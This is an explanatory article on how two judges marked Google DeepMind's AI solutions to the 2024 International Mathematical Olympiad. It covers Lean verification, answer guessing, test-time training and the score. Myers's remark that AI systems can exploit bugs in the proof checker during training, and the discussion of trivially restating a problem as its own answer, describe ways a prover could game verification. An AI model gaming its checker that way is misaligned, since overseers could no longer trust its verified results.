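# How Joseph Myers and Timothy Gowers marked Google DeepMind's solutions to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

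## Before July 2024: how the Olympiad is marked and who the judges were

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. In July 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran two of its systems on that year's six problems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in a formal language called Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions under the contest's rules and gave them 28 points out of 42. That was one point short of gold. The meaning of the score depends on how students' solutions are marked and on how much a computer had already checked before the judges began.

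### The contest and its medals

Each country sends up to six contestants, who are around 19 or younger and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. They may bring only writing and drawing instruments. Each problem is worth a whole number of points from zero to seven, so the maximum score is 42. These rules come from the July 2025 version of the IMO's *Regulations*, but the sessions and points were the same in 2024. Contestants may read the problems in up to three languages and write in their own.

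The participating countries propose the problems. A Problem Selection Committee appointed by the host cuts the proposals to a shortlist, and the Jury (the team leaders plus a chair) picks six from it. Everyone involved has to keep the shortlist secret until the next year's IMO is over.

The Jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking, so that normally no more than half the contestants get a medal and the golds, silvers and bronzes are in a ratio of about 1:2:3, or roughly one gold for every twelve contestants. In 2024, in Bath, the boundaries were 29 for gold, 22 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024), and 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. The next year the gold boundary was 35. A medal therefore depends on that year's contestants and problems, and a single point can decide which one a contestant gets. The New Zealand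 Maths Olympiad's *2024 IMO Results* show two students with silver on 22 points and a teammate with bronze on 21.

### How a script gets its marks

Coordinators mark the scripts. Before the contest, they write a mark scheme for each problem that sets out which steps earn which points, and the Jury approves it. The scheme is hard to draft because no contestant has tried the problem yet, so the coordinators have to guess what students will write.

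The blogger vEnhance (2025), a coordinator on P5, the fifth problem of 2024, recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the team spent most of a day on the first draft. In the problem, a snail has to cross a grid with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no two monsters share a column. A snail that meets a monster starts again from the top, remembering what it has seen. Contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough. The coordinators first solved the problem themselves, then classified every strategy that achieves the smallest number, so they knew in advance roughly what any correct script would contain.

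The finished scheme had items labelled A to K, but only two of them mattered for almost all scripts, and each was worth one point. One was for the idea behind the easier case, where the snail finds a monster it can get past on either side. The other was for the idea behind the harder case, where the snail finds two monsters and cuts in behind the one nearer the top. Most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. Some problems offer few marks for partial progress, so a student can see the idea for the easy case, write it down properly and still get only one point out of seven.

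The scripts for the second day arrived in the afternoon and the meetings began the next morning, so vEnhance read from about three o'clock until one in the morning. The leader and deputy leader of each team also read their own students' work against the same scheme. Normally, two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to try to agree on a score, which they sign. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators apply the same standard that they have applied to every other country. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the Problem Captain, who heads the coordinators on that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator and finally to the Jury. In 2024 no dispute came close to reaching the Jury. The leaders of the country that proposed the problem mark the host country's scripts, with the Problem Captain's help, because the host's leaders would otherwise be dealing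 with coordinators provided by their own organisation.

Most of the arguing is over partial marks. Myers observed in Jiang's forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025) that leaders are good at finding something in a script that loosely resembles an item in the marking scheme, and that coordinators are good at refusing to give marks for it. Coordinators also point out marks that a leader has missed. He considered partial credit generally hard to get on the third and sixth problems, traditionally the hardest of each day, where the most obvious ideas may earn nothing.

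The British team's 2024 scores support what he said and show how those few points can change a medal. Its six members scored 2, 0, 4, 0, 2 and 0 on P3, and 5, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0 on P6. Three of them fully solved the same four problems, for 28 points each. One scored nothing on the other two problems and won silver. Another scored two points on P3 and one on P6, for a total of 31 and a gold medal. The third scored two points on P3 and five on P6, for a total of 35 and also a gold medal.

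Contestants can also lose points on a proof that is basically right. In Renshaw's forum thread *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), Myers gave two examples from geometry. On the sixth problem of 2023, contestants could lose points for not ruling out degenerate arrangements of the figure. On the second problem of 2002, they could lose one point for not explaining why a point was the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle rather than of one of the circles that touch the triangle from outside. An experienced reader would see this immediately, but the marking scheme required the reason. Myers also wrote that coordinators have to read a contestant's solution even if it is twenty pages of algebra.

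Outsiders can't check any of this against the documents, because the IMO does not publish its mark schemes.

### Lean and what its kernel checks

Unlike students' solutions, AlphaProof's reached the judges in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to check every step. Lean users usually build on Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems that others have written in the language.

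In DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain the idea with about the smallest theorem there is: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. One way to write it in Lean, with a proof, is this:

```lean
theorem swap_example (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
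  · exact h.1
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q stand for any two propositions, `h` names the assumption that both hold, and the part after the last single colon, `Q ∧ P`, is the goal. The indented lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, first Q and then P. The next line proves Q with the second half of `h`, and the last line proves P with the first half. A proof of an olympiad problem has the same structure but far more lines and much stronger tactics.

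As the tactics run, they build a proof term, a single object that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. The kernel, a small program at the core of the system, only checks these terms. Lean's reference manual explains that this design lets people write tactics as elaborate as they like. A bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, because the kernel still has to accept the proof term that the tactic helps build.

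Someone who can't yet prove the last step can write `sorry` in place of `exact h.1`. Lean then treats the missing piece as an assumption, gives a warning and lets the user continue. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a user can list the axioms behind any theorem, and `sorryAx` in that list means that the theorem, or something it depends on, is incomplete.

A finished proof that passes the kernel proves the formal statement, provided that Lean's logic and the kernel itself are sound. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that was intended. If whoever wrote the example had meant "P or Q" but typed the symbol for "and", the kernel would still accept the proof. The AlphaProof team found faulty statements when they went through miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems in formal languages. Some were false as written, and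 others had assumptions that contradicted each other. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can "solve" such a problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

A marker still needs to read the statement at the top of a kernel-checked proof and compare it with the English problem, but doesn't need to search the proof for false steps.

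### What people expected of AI at the IMO

The best-known target for machines before 2024 was the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Its proposers framed it as a formal-to-formal test, in which the AI would receive each problem in Lean and answer in Lean. Under the draft rules, the AI would have the same time as the students, four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It could use any amount of hardware but not the internet, and it could earn no partial credit. Lean's kernel had to be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about the time a human judge spends on a script. The AI's makers had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

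In November 2023 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, pointed out that two of the three problems on the first day of that year's IMO asked contestants to determine a set rather than prove a given statement. He had never worked out how to state such a problem formally. If the problem is "determine all numbers with this property", then "the set of all numbers with this property" is a true answer, and Lean will accept it in one line. Miroslav Olšák, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a person could check the answer while the computer checked the proof.

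A new $10 million fund, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, backed by the trading firm XTX Markets, prompted that exchange. The prize required AI systems to read the problems as students do and to write solutions that human experts could grade. David Renshaw, who started the discussion, remarked that a lot of people were saying it would never happen. Myers had talked to XTX about the prize and wanted a limit on the length of solutions, so that coordinators would not have to read a thousand-page proof that no student could have written in the time allowed.

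Earlier results supported the doubters. The strongest systems that Hubert and colleagues list from before the 2024 contest solved between 36.6% and 43.4% of the test portion of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems that are mostly much easier than those at the IMO. Even the most advanced provers could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems.

Geometry was the exception. In January 2024 DeepMind presented the first AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the results "stunning and breathtaking", according to the London Institute's *AI at the Olympiad*. Google DeepMind later reported that the same system solved 53% of all IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years. But geometry usually makes up only one or two of the IMO's six problems, and AlphaGeometry could not solve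 the others. A medal also required a prover for algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and published results in those subjects gave little reason to expect a medal that summer.

### The two judges

Timothy Gowers won a gold medal at the IMO as a student and later the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Much of his work is in combinatorics. Not long before the 2024 contest, he and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers that grow little when their members are added to one another. He brought experience of both research and the contest to the judging, but had no record of writing Lean.

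Myers won two IMO gold medals. He also chaired the Problem Selection Committee for the 2024 IMO, so he knew the six problems before any contestant did. *An aperiodic monotile*, which he co-wrote, presented a single shape that can tile the plane but only in patterns that never repeat. In the summer of 2024 he was translating that work into Lean. He also contributes to Mathlib.

As Myers explained in Wieser's forum thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), he wrote formal Lean statements of every shortlisted problem outside geometry before the contest began. He also had formal solutions ready for the ones that became P1 and P6, and he formalised P2 during the IMO. For P2 he followed a solution from the mark scheme by the mathematician Ben Green, so he had seen at least that scheme. By the end of the year he had formalised P5 and P3 too, and his proof for P5 was longer than any IMO proof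 then in Mathlib's archive. He was well placed to notice if a Lean statement did not match its problem, because he had translated the same problems himself and knew what choices that involved.

Hubert and colleagues write that DeepMind's evaluation protocol, set before the contest, included an agreement that Gowers and Myers would act as independent expert judges of any solutions the systems produced and award points under the official IMO rules. In its announcement and paper, DeepMind did not give the date of the agreement, say whether it paid the judges, or explain what would happen if they disagreed. It also described no equivalent of the leader who argues for a student's script or of the appeals process that ends with the Jury.

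## July 2024: how the problems were translated, solved or left unsolved

The protocol that named the judges also limited what DeepMind could change once the contest began. According to Hubert and colleagues, the team stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the official release of the six problems, so nobody could then tune the system by hand to suit them. AlphaProof could still train itself on the problems, which is how it solved P1, P2 and P6.

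### What AlphaProof had learned beforehand

AlphaProof is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the assumptions so far and the goals that remain, then suggests a few tactics to try next and estimates how many steps are left. A search program runs the tactics in Lean, gets a new state from each, and mostly explores the branches that look closest to a finished proof. DeepMind adapted the method from AlphaZero, its earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. Unlike in board games, a goal can split in two, and both parts then need a proof, so the search favours the part that looks harder.

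The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib. Next, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and its successes were used to train it further. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it. This stage of training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of work by one of Google's AI chips). These figures describe the system in the 2025 paper, and the July 2024 version had similar training.

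### The dispute over translation

As soon as the problems came out, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One objection is that this did part of AlphaProof's task for it, because contestants have to work out for themselves what a paragraph about a snail and some monsters means mathematically.

Hubert and colleagues reply that they had consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problem, not whether it could translate English under contest conditions. They add that contestants receive translations if they need them, and that in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator produced correct Lean versions of P1, P2 and P6.

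The comparison with contestants' translations is weak. A student has as much to understand in a French version of P5 as in the English one, whereas a Lean version fixes the exact meaning of every term.

The side experiment is better evidence because it covers the three problems that AlphaProof solved. It also fits the translator's earlier record. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator got 60% right with one attempt at each: 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. But during the contest the experts were writing their own versions, so they could tell which automatic ones were right. A system working alone would have had to rely on its own translation, and a mistake could have kept it from solving a problem. The hand translation removed that risk, though it probably didn't increase the number of problems AlphaProof solved.

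Google DeepMind also tried a separate Gemini-based system that needed no translation. The company wrote that the system's results on the 2024 problems "showed great promise" but published no score.

### Where the answers came from

In P1, contestants must find every real number α for which n always divides ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋, whatever positive whole number n is. Here ⌊x⌋ means the largest whole number that is not above x. Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed that the system received the problem in roughly this form:

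```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

The long line describes the set of all real α with the required property. The symbol `∣` means "divides", and the sum runs over k from 1 to n. The underscore is a placeholder for the answer, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof.

To fill the blank, DeepMind gave the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model some worked examples and let it run Python code. The model generated 500 candidate answers, because DeepMind wanted the right one to be among them even if many others were wrong. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for P1, 98% for P2 and only 7% for P6.

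If all 500 candidates for each problem had been different and only one had been right, about 5 wrong answers would have remained for P1, 10 for P2 and 464 for P6. Hubert and colleagues don't give the number of distinct candidates, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates. Many of the P6 candidates were probably repeats, because the answer is a single whole number and only a limited number of whole numbers are plausible guesses.

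The difference between the problems makes sense mathematically. A wrong answer to P1 usually fails on one simple example. The guess "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 is not divisible by 2. P6 is about functions f from rational numbers to rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants must find the smallest c such that, for any such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. To rule out 1, a solver needs a function that gives two values, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The solver must also prove that no function gives more than two values, which is the harder part, and ten minutes of search was unlikely to be enough for it.

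The Lean files that DeepMind published already contain the answers, the even integers for P1 and the number 2 for P6, so many readers suspected that humans had supplied them. Kevin Buzzard, who had raised the problem of "determine" questions the year before, wrote in Wieser's thread that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if humans had done so. Gowers replied on Twitter that nobody had told the program what to prove. He said it had made several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, eliminated lots of them with simple counterexamples and worked on a small shortlist. He didn't consider this cheating, but thought it was more brute-force than a mathematician's method. His account fits P1 and P2 well. For P6, the shortlist was small only if Gemini had proposed few different numbers.

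Buzzard's old loophole was still open in principle. In AaronHu's forum thread *The set of all even numbers* (2024), the Lean developer Mario Carneiro asked what would stop an AI from copying the left-hand side of P1 into the blank. Wieser asked in return what stops a human contestant from doing the same. In practice, a marker would read the answer and reject it in both cases. Myers commented in the thread that P1 would be awkward to mark automatically, since its answer can reasonably be written in several ways. For P2, P5 and P6, it is clear what a fully simplified answer looks like.

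### Why the answer to P1 is the even integers

A proof has to show that every even integer works and that no other number does. Chen (2024) gives a short human proof in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, but AlphaProof's proof may have been different.

If α is an integer, the sum is α × n(n + 1)/2. When α is even, this is a multiple of n. When α is odd, n = 2 gives 3α, which is odd, so the condition fails.

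Suppose α is not an integer. Adding 2 to α adds n(n + 1) to the sum, which doesn't affect whether n divides it, so it is enough to consider α between −1 and 1. If α is positive, let m be the first whole number for which mα reaches 1. The first m − 1 terms are all 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, and m doesn't divide it. If α is negative, let m be the first whole number for which mα drops below −1. The first m − 1 terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(m + 1), and again m doesn't divide it.

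Chen's notes, as of 26 July 2024, make a small and easy mistake in the negative case. They stop at the first m for which mα is at most −1. With α = −1/2, that gives m = 2 and a sum of −2, which is divisible by 2 when the proof needs it not to be. The error is easy to fix, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

### Training on the problem itself

Once AlphaProof had a candidate answer, it needed a full proof. For P1, P2 and P6, it used test-time reinforcement learning, which means it continued training on variants of each problem while trying to solve it.

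Gemini writes the variants using 791 example pairs of problems and variants. The examples follow familiar problem-solving advice, such as trying a simpler case, a more general one, an analogy or an intermediate result. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal. Promising variants become the starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds in the published procedure, which yields hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem. For P1, a helpful variant might be the same claim restricted to α between 0 and 1.

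AlphaProof then resumes its usual training, but only on the original problem and its variants. It solves some of the easier variants and uses their proofs to update its network. The improved network can solve harder variants, and may eventually solve the original problem. In July 2024 this took two to three days for each of the three problems.

The freeze excluded human help with the mathematics, since the system generated its own problem variants and Lean checked the proofs. It still allowed the network to change between problems, and the network that proved P6 had spent days specialising in it.

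The extra training also helped AlphaProof on older problems. With search alone, averaging 12 TPU-hours per problem, it solved 43.7% of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. Test-time training raised that to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500.

### The Lean proofs of P2 and P6

In P2, contestants must find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The only such pair is a = b = 1, for which the divisor is always 2.

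The solution uses M = ab + 1. Choose a large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 when divided by M. A short calculation shows that M divides the common divisor for n − 1. If the sequence is constant from that term on, M also divides the next two terms. The first of these implies that a and b both leave remainder −1 when divided by M. The second then implies that M divides 2, so M is 2 and both a and b are 1. Chen wrote that, as far as anybody seemed to know at the time, every solution depended on ab + 1 or its prime factors.

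AlphaProof's proof of P2 starts with an induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`, as Floris van Doorn, a Lean user who read the first lines, pointed out in Wieser's thread. The induction is valid but achieves nothing, because the whole proof takes place inside the first case and the other case is trivial. In training, AlphaProof lost a point for every tactic, which favours short proofs. But its search stops at the first proof it finds, and its training didn't reward readability.

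The proof of P6 has similarly odd notation, such as `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. DeepMind's Lean experts added comments to the published versions to help readers follow them.

The P6 proof is also mathematically unusual. In an article published shortly before the 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI compared it with the organisers' seven solutions and found that it resembled none of them. People solve the problem by proving general facts about the function, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the defining condition repeatedly and worked through a long list of cases. Epoch AI's author suspected that most mathematicians would consider this kind of grinding a dead end for interesting problems. That may be true of research, but only five contestants solved P6 by any method, so a solution by grinding was not easy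 to find.

### The geometry problem

DeepMind gave P4 to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib lacked so much olympiad geometry that it was impractical even to state many such problems in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2's symbolic engine works out everything that follows from a diagram by fixed rules about angles, lengths and ratios. When that isn't enough, a language model adds a point to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

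In the triangle ABC, AB is the shortest side and BC the longest, and I is the centre of the inscribed circle. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The points X and Y lie on BC, and the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inscribed circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. Contestants must prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

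The problem is difficult because midpoints have little to do with the centre of the inscribed circle. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that E makes triangle ABE similar to YBI, and triangle ALE similar to IPC. The ratios from those pairs lead to two more pairs of similar triangles, which show that the two parts of angle KIL, on either side of AI, equal the angles at Y and X in triangle XPY. Since the three angles of that triangle add up to 180°, angles KIL and XPY also add up to 180°, as required.

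This took 19 seconds after the system received the formal version, so the figure excludes translation time. The first AlphaGeometry could not have done it, because its language could not express a sum of angles.

Chervonyi and colleagues list the solution among those their geometry experts credit with "superhuman creativity", since a contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. That seems too strong, because Chen's notes, dated the day after DeepMind's announcement, also solve P4 by adding one point, the reflection of A through I, and finish with a few lines about angles.

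### Why P3 and P5 remained unsolved

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, which was AlphaProof's weak subject in general. Hubert and colleagues report these success rates on the past IMO problems, which comprise 107 in algebra, 74 in number theory and 77 in combinatorics:

| Average computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
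| 12 TPU-hours of search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days of test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days of test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

More computing helped AlphaProof much less in combinatorics than in other areas. If it had a one-in-five chance of solving each of two unrelated combinatorics problems, it would fail on both 64% of the time. Its failure on both in July was therefore likely given its record, although the record doesn't explain why it failed.

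Part of the difficulty with P5 was translating it into Lean, which the experts tried and failed to do throughout the first day. A formal version must specify what a strategy is, what the snail remembers and what it means for a strategy to work against every arrangement of monsters. Myers thought that someone writing such a statement could easily make a mistake unless they also formalised a solution. DeepMind eventually had Lean versions of both problems but didn't release them, and it has not said how long AlphaProof worked on either.

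Myers found P3 easy to state formally, so translation can't explain why it went unsolved. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers in which, from some point on, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Contestants must prove that the terms in odd positions, or those in even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle, so there is no answer to guess. P5 does have an answer, 3, but Gemini's candidates included it, so guessing wasn't the obstacle.

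Some participants in Wieser's thread wondered why a computer couldn't try out strategies for P5. Wieser replied that simulation can suggest a strategy but proves nothing unless it covers everything the opponent might do. P5 allows 2023 × 2022 × … × 2 arrangements of the monsters, a number with more than 5,800 digits.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. Epoch AI's author argued that P3 and P5 depend on seeing a deeper structure and can't be solved by grinding through them, as AlphaProof did with P6. This is plausible, but it is based on a reading of the problems, not on any record of what AlphaProof tried. Another possible explanation is that AlphaProof trained on fewer accurately translated combinatorics problems, because the automatic translator got only a third of them right. Hubert and colleagues did not test this.

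The length of Myers's own Lean solutions gives a rough idea of how much work was involved, though he wrote for human readers and AlphaProof did not. He submitted a record-length proof of P5 to Mathlib on 6 November 2024 and an even longer one of P3 on 1 December. His P5 solution also relied on two additions that Mathlib had not yet accepted, so AlphaProof would have had to do without some of that groundwork in July.

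## July 2024: how the proofs were marked and what 28 points meant

Gowers and Myers had four solutions to mark. According to Hubert and colleagues, Lean's kernel first checked AlphaProof's proofs of P1, P2 and P6, and the judges then gave each the full seven points. AlphaGeometry 2's proof of P4 also earned full points. DeepMind published these marks without explaining what the two men had checked, but the proofs give a good idea of the task.

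### What the kernel left to judge

DeepMind put the finished Lean proofs through an extra automatic check because AlphaProof's software uses private placeholder axioms during its search, for instance to set aside one half of a split goal while it works on the other. DeepMind ran each proof through the standard Lean program as a complete file and used a custom command to confirm that it relied only on Lean's three commonly accepted axioms. A year later, Myers warned in Jiang's thread that this kind of check is more complicated than one might hope, and that AI systems can discover bugs in the process that verifies their proofs during training. DeepMind published the three proofs, so outsiders could run them too.

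A marker would then have had to compare each Lean statement with the English problem, because a small slip can change the problem completely. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, while P2 asks about positive whole numbers. If a translator forgot to exclude zero, every pair (0, b) would satisfy the condition, because the greatest common divisor would always be b. In P6, at least one of two equations must hold for each x and y, and which one holds may vary. If a translator wrote instead that the same equation holds for all x and y, the hardest problem of the contest would become routine, because the function would have to satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Then f(r) + f(−r) would always be 0, and the answer would be 1 instead of 2.

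Myers could draw on his own Lean versions of the three problems. He said in Wieser's thread that his solutions directly followed human ones. He had also noticed that when he wrote a solution as well as a statement, he tended to move conditions into separate definitions that were easier to prove things about. DeepMind's experts put everything into a single theorem, so he had to decide whether two differently structured statements meant the same thing rather than look for matching text.

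The judges also had to check the answers, but a finished Lean file doesn't show whether a person or a machine supplied them. For that, the judges had to rely on DeepMind's description of how Gemini and AlphaProof had found the answers, a description Gowers repeated in public.

Floris van Doorn, who had spotted the pointless induction on the number 12 in the proof of P2, thought a student would still get full marks for starting that way, because IMO marking is very forgiving of wrong or useless material as long as the right material is also there. Kevin Lacker, another participant, agreed that the proof was completely valid, just weird. Their views are consistent with the judges' decision. Lean's kernel also rejects a proof that skips a degenerate case or leaves out a reason, which protected AlphaProof from a common way of losing points.

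Myers took the odd steps more seriously. He noted that language models sometimes do better when they produce extra text before an answer, even filler, and suggested that AlphaProof might have learned to add harmless nonsense where it needed more "thinking" time. The design that DeepMind later published makes this unlikely for whole steps. The network's only input is the current state of the proof, so a useless step can't carry over any computation that the state doesn't record. Extra symbols inside a single step might still have helped.

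Myers, who had been a coordinator at earlier Olympiads, told the New York Times (Roberts, 2024) that he had tried to assess the AI's attempts "consistently with how human attempts were judged this year". But two people could not reproduce the whole process. The post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, from the following year, stresses that coordinators keep marks consistent by discussing them with each other and with problem captains. The lack of such discussion probably made no difference to the 2024 marks, because it mainly settles what an incomplete solution is worth, and a complete proof gets seven points.

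### The proof without a kernel

P4 was different because AlphaGeometry 2 doesn't use Lean. A person can follow the steps of its proof, but no separate kernel checks them, so a bug in the engine could have left a false step in the proof. Hubert and colleagues describe the judging only for AlphaProof's three solutions. Google DeepMind wrote that the judges scored the solutions under the IMO's rules and that every solved problem got a perfect score. It didn't say how they checked P4. Presumably they read it much as a coordinator reads a student's script.

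In P4, whether certain points run clockwise or anticlockwise would have deserved attention. Chervonyi and colleagues express sums of angles as equations about the directions of lines. A line has no front or back, so these equations fix an angle only up to multiples of 180°. In P4, such an equation could mean that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°, as required, or that they are equal. They add up to 180° if K, I, L and Y, P, X run the same way round, and they are equal if the two sets of points run opposite ways.

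AlphaGeometry 2 lists facts of this kind in its proofs as checks on the diagram. But a diagram shows only one triangle, and the problem covers every triangle in which AB is the shortest side and BC the longest. A strict marker could ask why the order of the points never changes, as coordinators in 2002 asked why a point was the centre of one circle and not another. Gowers and Myers took no points off, whether or not they raised this.

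### The score

The marks for P1 to P6 were 7, 7, 0, 7, 0 and 7, which add up to 28. Bajnok, Berman and Treviño (2025), in *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*, give the number of students with each mark on each problem, so the two can be set side by side:

| Problem | AI systems' mark | Students with 7 | Students with 1 to 6 | Students with 0 | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
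| P1 | 7 | 413 | 167 | 29 | 5.57 |
| P2 | 7 | 156 | 236 | 217 | 2.54 |
| P3 | 0 | 8 | 100 | 501 | 0.44 |
| P4 | 7 | 393 | 87 | 129 | 4.85 |
| P5 | 0 | 154 | 139 | 316 | 2.25 |
| P6 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 482 | 0.40 |

The systems' results don't follow the students' order of difficulty. The systems solved P6, which only five students solved, but failed on P5, which about as many students solved as solved P2.

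Students with 28 points shared 59th place, behind the 58 gold medallists, and those with 27 shared 76th. So 17 students scored 28, the top of the silver range.

"One point short of gold" is true but slightly misleading, because the systems needed another whole problem to reach gold. A student can get from 28 to 29 with a good idea on an unsolved problem. AlphaProof has nothing to submit unless it finds a complete proof, so its mark on each problem was always going to be 0 or 7, and the next possible total after 28 was 35.

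### Would a student have found another point?

In June 2025 Ralph Furman, a participant in Jiang's thread, wrote that he considered the 2024 result "morally" a gold. He argued that any student who solved P1, P2, P4 and P6 would definitely get at least one partial mark on the other two problems, and he thought that even careless text from a language model would earn one.

Myers disagreed. He replied to Furman that coordinators resist leaders' doubtful claims and that the third and sixth problems rarely yield partial credit. He added that the same strictness applies to AI-written text, however the AI's developers might want to interpret it.

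The unsolved problems were P3 and P5, though, and his remark about difficult problems fits only P3, on which 501 of the 609 students scored zero. On P5, 293 students, or 48%, got at least one point, and 97 of them got exactly one. As vEnhance explained, a single idea about how the snail gets past a monster was enough for that point. The correct answer alone, which Gemini had guessed, was probably not enough.

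Furman was talking about very strong students, so averages over all contestants aren't enough to test the claim. One of the five students who solved P6, Haojia Shi, had a perfect score, so at most four can have had the same pattern of solutions as the AI systems. Students who came close are a better test. The British Mathematical Olympiad published the British team's marks, and the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for Singapore and the one for China give the marks of another twelve students.

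Six of these 18 students fully solved P1, P2, P4 and P5 and no other problem. Three of them, one British and two Singaporean, scored nothing on P3 or P6 and won silver with 28 points. The other three scored between three and seven points on those two problems and won gold.

But four other students in the three teams solved P1, P2 and P4 but neither P3 nor P5, the two problems the AI systems also failed to solve. They scored 4, 3, 2 and 2 points on those two problems. Surprisingly, all but one of these points came from P3, where partial marks were rare. With a full solution to P6, any of the four would have scored more than 29 points in total.

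This is a small sample from three of the best teams, but it suggests that Furman was right about what would usually happen and wrong to say "definitely". His argument is also about an extra point that a hypothetical student would probably have earned, which is not a reason to give one to the program. DeepMind reported no partial solution to P3 or P5 that the judges could have marked.

### Sixty hours and nine hours

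Gowers himself raised a more serious problem with the medal comparison. In a thread on X on 25 July 2024, the day of the announcement, he wrote that the program had achieved a silver-medal performance "in a certain sense". It had beaten all but about 60 of the contestants, but had needed more than 60 hours for some of the problems. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes his view that students with that much time per problem would "undoubtedly have scored higher". He still considered the result well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before, and expected solving times to fall as the systems became more efficient.

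Kevin Buzzard made the same objection in Wieser's thread within minutes of the news. He asked, with a smile, whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, and said the students would have solved far more problems in that time. He then congratulated the team on easily beating the previous state of the art. Wieser replied that there were probably other requirements for a medal, such as being human and under 20.

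The students had nine hours for six problems, an average of an hour and a half each. Sixty hours is nearly seven times the length of the whole contest and forty times that average. Extra time matters even to very strong solvers. vEnhance, a coordinator in both 2024 and 2025, normally feels lucky to solve a problem as hard as P3 or P6 within four and a half hours.

Reports differ on how long the problems took. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) counted the quick one among the three that AlphaProof solved, but Hubert and colleagues write that each of those took two to three days. Their later paper is the better source because it describes the method in detail, so the quick problem was most likely P4.

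Under the students' time limit, all of AlphaProof's proofs would have come too late. Only P4 would have counted, for a total of 7 points, and a bronze medal required at least 16. DeepMind might have done better if it had prepared for a short contest and used more chips, but it did not test this.

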